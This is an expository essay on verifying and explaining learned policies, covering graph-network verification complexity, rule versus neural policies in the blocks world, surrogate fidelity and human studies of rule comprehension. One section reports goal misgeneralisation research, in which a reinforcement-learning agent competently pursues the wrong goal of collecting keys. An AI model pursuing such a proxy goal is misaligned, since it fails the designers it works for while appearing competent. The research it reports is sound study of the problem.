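A typical verification question for a graph neural network is whether any input graph leads to a forbidden output. Ordinary verification methods can help if the graph has a fixed size. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who took networks that schedule computing jobs and verified them by rewriting the message passing as an ordinary feed-forward network. This rewriting depends on the graph, so a proof for ten objects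 doesn't carry over to eleven.

The same paper reports a result by Sälzer and Lange for graphs of unlimited size: verification is undecidable if a node can have any number of neighbours, but becomes decidable if that number is limited. The blocks world has no such limit when the floor is one of the objects, because any number of blocks can stand on it.

Verification can be extremely hard even when the number of neighbours is limited. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (2026) shows this for networks that add up their messages. NEXPTIME-hard means at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

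Real computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, which makes verification easier in theory. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves that verification is decidable for networks with such numbers. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) extends this to networks in which every node also receives a summary of the whole graph, like the global node in Janisch and colleagues' network. Verifying these networks is hard because the smallest graph with a forbidden output may be enormous. Limiting the number of nodes lowers the theoretical difficulty, but in the paper's prototype, verification time rose dramatically when the graph grew from one node to two.

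It might be easier to prove that a property holds for most large graphs. *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (2026) studies the proportion of graphs that satisfy a property as the graphs grow. How to decide whether that proportion settles at a fixed value is still an open question, which the paper describes as relevant to verifying graph networks on large graphs. Even if the proportion approached 100%, there could still be exceptions at every size.

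A proof about a policy also has to cover more than one output. Ståhlberg and colleagues train networks to classify each possible move as good or bad. Verifying such a policy would require proving the same things about the moves it classifies as good as about the moves a rule policy allows.

Undecidability doesn't rule out a proof for a particular network, just as it doesn't rule out the proofs for particular rule policies. But it is easier for a person to start a proof from a short rule policy. The two rules for clearing x specify which features rise and fall, so finding 2n + H takes little work. With a network, a person would first have to find out what its numbers represent, because the weights don't specify which features rise and fall.

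## Do rules give explanations that can be checked after the conditions change?

A proof covers only the conditions it assumes. The proof for clearing a block assumed that the table had room for every block, so it no longer applies if someone moves the robot to a table too small to hold them all. People may then have to judge the policy by the reasons for its decisions, which are easy to record for a rule policy. If the policy moves block c to the floor, the record may show that c was clear and on b, and that the unstacking rule allows this move.

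Calling this record an explanation can mean that the rule caused the move, that a person can understand the rule, or that the record shows the move was right. These claims are independent. For example, a rule with forty conditions may cause a move even if nobody can follow it, and a rule that is easy to understand may pick the wrong block.

### Did the rule cause the action?

For crisp rules, which either apply or don't, the record is a faithful explanation, meaning it gives the actual cause of the decision. The program found the rule's conditions among the facts, so it carried out the rule's action. If c had not been clear, the rule would not have allowed the move. The explanation remains faithful with more blocks, a new goal or a faulty camera, because the same program chooses the action in the same way.

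A full explanation must also cover why the policy took one allowed action rather than another. In the problem with two towers of five blocks, the unstacking rule allows the policy to move either a or t, but only moving t helps. If the policy breaks ties alphabetically, it moves a. The recorded reason, that a was clear and on another block, is equally true of t, so it doesn't explain why the policy moved a instead.

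When rules are weighted, an action may have no single cause. In Jiang and Luo's cliff-walking policy, a rule with a weight of 0.990 moves the agent right whenever it is above the bottom row. Two other rules, with weights of 0.561 and 0.411, move it down when it is in the last column. In that column, moving right has a value of 0.990 and moving down a value of about 0.965, so the agent walks into the wall about half the time. When it moves down, two rules and a random draw have produced the action.

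A reader could have predicted this flaw from the printed rules, but would have underestimated its size from the new start. The rules imply that the agent wastes about one move for every step down the last column, which means one from the training start and four from the new start in the top right corner. The measured returns correspond to 0.9 and 5.5 wasted moves. Jiang and Luo don't print the many rules with lower weights, which may account for some of the difference.

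Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 would remove those hidden rules but not the conflict. If the rule for moving right took priority, the agent would push against the wall forever.

Invented predicates make a faithful explanation harder to read. Under the STACK rules, the policy moves c onto d because pred3(d) and pred4(c,d) are true. To understand this, a reader has to replace each name with its definition until only "on", "top" and "isFloor" are left. Jiang and Luo do this and find that pred1 has no meaningful interpretation. They also find pred4 needlessly complicated, because its main purpose is to pick out clear blocks on the floor and two conditions would be enough for that.

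### Rules extracted from a network

A neural policy has no rules to record, but researchers can collect its decisions and fit a simpler model to them, such as a decision tree. The rules of this simpler model, called a surrogate, describe what the network does, but the network doesn't use them to choose actions.

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, which *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) defines as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. The states came from running each trained network for 1,000 attempts.

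A surrogate with high fidelity, meaning it usually chooses the same action as the original policy, can still earn a very different return. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, a decision tree agreed with a deep Q-network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed in only 73% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's return.

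One reason is that some disagreements matter more than others. Disagreements also add up over a long attempt, as rare mistakes did for the early decision lists. Once the surrogate chooses a different action from the network, it may reach states that the network never visited and for which the surrogate had no examples.

Perfect fidelity can also be uninformative. One of Qian and colleagues' networks took the same action throughout Ms. Pac-Man, so every surrogate matched it trivially.

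Even when agreement is useful, it shows only that the rules and the network choose the same actions. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this external fidelity. Internal fidelity, by its definition, requires the surrogate to reach its decisions in the same way as the original model. In the DoorKey grids where the only key matches the door, for example, a network might pick up any key it sees. The rule "pick up the key whose colour matches the door" would agree with the network every time, although the network ignores colour. Internal fidelity is hard to measure. One method compares which inputs matter most to each model, but two models can rely on the same inputs and combine them differently.

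A surrogate's agreement with its network may also weaken outside the training conditions. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tested this with a linear surrogate for a network that predicts California house prices. Both were trained on homes in the middle 80% of the income range. For homes in the lowest 10%, the surrogate's fidelity score fell to 0.289. For the highest 10%, the score stayed stable, but the relationship between the network's predictions and actual prices changed. A surrogate can therefore keep matching a network whose predictions have become less reliable.

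*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) changed the correlations between inputs in artificial data sets. MUSE, which produces if-then rules, lost the most fidelity of the methods compared. The paper's own method, ROPE, lost less than 10%, so surrogates can be made more robust. But neither study involved a policy or a changing number of objects.

In the blocks world, a surrogate fitted to a network's moves could badly mislead people once there are more blocks. Hazra and De Raedt's graph network did as well as their two rules on the three-block training problems, and someone who fitted rules to its moves on those problems might have obtained the same two rules. With more blocks, the network did no better than random play, while the rules would still have reached the goal. The rules would therefore have explained the network wrongly on the larger problems, where people most needed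 an explanation.

A developer can avoid this by discarding the network and using the extracted rules as the policy. The rules then cause every action, but the developer has to test them as a new policy. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) test the policy while simplifying extracted trees, which they say often remain too complex for people to understand. After each proposed cut, their program runs the shortened policy to measure its return.

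### What a reader could detect after a change

Suppose the policy uses crisp rules and someone reads the record of each decision. What that person could notice depends on what has changed.

When the policy moves a instead of t in the ten-block problem, every statement in the record is true, and the record would look the same in a three-block problem where the move was correct. The warning sign is that the unstacking rule doesn't refer to b or to the blocks above b. A reader could notice this before anyone added a block, but only by comparing the rule with the task.

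If no rule applies, the record shows that the policy stopped or moved at random, which is the clearest sign from a rule policy that the situation is unfamiliar. A network that can take the larger problem as input produces an action anyway, without any such sign.

If the goal changes from putting a on b to putting c on d, the record of the goal rule contains goal_on(c,d), so a reader can confirm that the policy is using the new goal. The record of the unstacking rule contains no goal, so it doesn't show whether the policy is making room for c or just taking towers apart.

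When a goal has two parts, the policy can get stuck in a loop that a reader can't detect from the record of any single move. Suppose a, b and c are on the floor, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. If the goal rule takes priority and the policy breaks ties alphabetically, the policy first puts a on b. Block b is now covered, so the unstacking rule puts a back on the floor, and the policy starts again. Each time the policy puts a on b, the record correctly shows that the goal requires this and that both blocks were clear.

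**Changed dynamics.** On a floor with room for only three stacks, the unstacking rule can select an impossible move even though all its conditions are true. The record doesn't show the problem because the rule doesn't include the move's expected result. With a description of each action, such as MOOSE requires, a program could check after each move whether the expected facts had become true. A single failure might be chance, but if moves normally fail 10% of the time and independently, three failures in a row should happen only once in a thousand sets of three attempts.

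A pyramid among the blocks would cause the same problem, because the record would correctly state that it was clear.

Rules help most with finding wrong facts, provided the reader can see the scene. If the record lists "b is clear" as a reason but c is on b, the reader can spot the error. The unstacking rule uses only three facts, so the reader has only three to check, even with a hundred blocks. Comparing the recorded facts with the scene could also expose a reasoning shortcut, such as a system labelling lit lamps as unlit.

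A reader who sees only the list of facts can check much less. A program can catch contradictions, such as top(b) and on(c,b), but it will miss a false fact that is consistent with the others. If the camera misses an object, that object won't be in the list.

### The agent that kept collecting keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural agent whose apparent goal changed when the proportions of objects changed. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up keys by walking over them and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

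Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an agent from images on 100,000 generated mazes, for 200 million time steps. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. They then tested the agent on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display in the corner of the screen. Its average return was much lower than in training.

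Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still moves competently but seems to pursue the wrong goal. They say it learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. This is a good strategy when keys are scarce, since every key will open a chest.

Here is a rule policy with a similar fault, written as a decision list:

- goTo(X) if key(X)
- goTo(X) if chest(X), hasKey

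Reversing the order gives a policy under which the agent opens a chest as soon as it has a key. The table shows on which visits the agent opens a chest under each policy, ignoring objects it passes on the way.

| | 3 keys, 6 chests | 6 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Key rule has preference | Visits 4, 5 and 6 | Visits 7, 8 and 9 |
| Chest rule has preference | Visits 2, 4 and 6 | Visits 2, 4 and 6 |

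In the training proportions, both policies open three chests in six visits. Training would only slightly favour the better policy, because Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per time step, so opening a chest 20 steps later reduces its reward by only 2%.

A rule learner could therefore make the same mistake as the network. But someone could read the key rule before deployment and see that the agent will collect every key first, however many there are, without running it in a maze full of keys. The rules in this example are invented, though, because Langosco and colleagues trained only neural agents.

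The reader would still have to realise that the number of keys might matter, as would a tester. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a newer version of the task and compares the true goal with one that also rewards keys. The two goals lead to similar behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but usually not in those with 10 keys and 3 chests, because an agent that values keys makes long detours for them.

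Reading the rules also wouldn't show whether the agent's behaviour is wrong, because that depends on what the designer wanted, which isn't in the rules. Collecting every key first would be sensible if the keys were about to disappear. The rules also look the same whether training favoured keys for their own sake or as a way to open chests.

Even a network's apparent goal is a guess based on its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain what they saw. In CoinRun, another of their games, the agent trained with a coin that was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, they made the wall passable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall,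 so an explanation based on those estimates would have been wrong about where the agent was heading.

Finally, reading the rules wouldn't reveal a mistake about what counts as a key. If a labelling function treated the icons in the inventory as keys in the maze, "go to X if X is a key" would send the agent towards them. The record of an actual decision, however, would show the location of the supposed key.

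### Can people understand learned rules?

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) measured understanding by whether people could apply a logic program to new cases. In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the programming language Prolog answered seven questions about each of four programs for family relationships, such as "grandparent". The programs used ordinary names such as "mother" for some students and meaningless names such as "q2" for others.

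Ordinary names made the programs easier to understand. Students who could say what a program meant also did better on the questions. For "grandfather", they averaged 6.68 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for those who gave a wrong meaning. An invented predicate for "parent" didn't help in general. There was weak evidence (p = 0.09) that it helped with "great-grandparent", where it reduced eight rules to three, but only when the names were meaningless and students answered the questions before naming the program.

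The hardest program was "ancestor", the only recursive one. Only 32 of the 78 students identified it correctly, and those who gave a wrong meaning averaged 3.08. The definition of "above" that works for towers of any height has the same recursive form, so it is the kind of definition people found hardest to read. However, everyone received "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have lowered the scores.

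The second experiment used "grandparent" again but disguised it as a rule about chemical reactions. Of 22 students asked to work out the rule from examples, only 13 tried to state it, and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions, then 5.24 after seeing the rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned from the same examples. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

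The improvement is large, though the first score may understate what the students could do. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those five would have earned about 2.5 points. Many students probably gave no answer when they had no rule to apply. The experiment tested whether people could follow a correct rule, but not whether they could recognise an incorrect one.

Rules can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took territories on three islands and won by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. Everyone answered 15 questions, studied nine examples with the correct moves, and answered 15 more. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules a program had learned.

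The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people recruited online, all with middling scores at the start. The explanations had different effects depending on how far away the win was:

| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Better performance (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse performance (p = 0.005) |

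The short rule for winning in two moves is to make two threats at once and leave the opponent with none. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out in full. From people's descriptions of their strategies, Ai and colleagues estimate that the online participants could learn roughly two of its clauses and a group of students roughly four. They suggest that people did worse because people had learned only part of the rule.

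They conclude that learned rules help only within a "cognitive window". The rules must be short enough to learn, and applying them must take less effort than solving the problem without them.

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. A standard correction for comparing three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets that threshold. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which Ai and colleagues attribute partly to adults already knowing the game. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), keeps the idea of a cognitive window and adds the order of lessons, on the theory that a good order reduces the number of examples people need.

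Many real rule sets, such as MOOSE's 167 rules for Barman, are longer than any in these experiments. The participants had only minutes to study the rules, and an engineer could take days, so the limit of two to four clauses doesn't apply directly, but nobody is likely to keep 167 rules in mind.

A person can follow one decision without understanding the whole rule set, but in a decision list, the 100th rule applies only if the 99 above it don't. Muggleton and colleagues report a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described categories three times as accurately when each rule stood alone as when the rules formed a list. A program could check the higher rules and show the reader only the conditions that affected the decision.

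Large decision trees have similar problems. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites an argument by Lipton that a deep tree can be harder to read than a small neural network. The paper measures interpretability without people, by how much time and memory a policy needs to choose an action. This makes many policies easy to compare, but it can't show whether the names in a policy are meaningless. For example, Qian and colleagues' tree for Ms. Pac-Man starts by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, where feature 13 is a number from a neural network.

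Qian and colleagues also ran a study in which 50 people worked out the action such a tree gives in four game positions, then rated their trust in the tree. They conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust, but someone can follow the numbers to the right answer without knowing what feature 13 represents. Trust is also useful only when it is warranted, and Ai and colleagues cite research showing that people may rely too heavily on explanations from systems that are wrong.

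No participant in these experiments was asked to find a rule that would fail under new conditions. Researchers could test this ability directly by showing people rules learned with three blocks, some sound and some missing a condition, and asking which would still work with ten.
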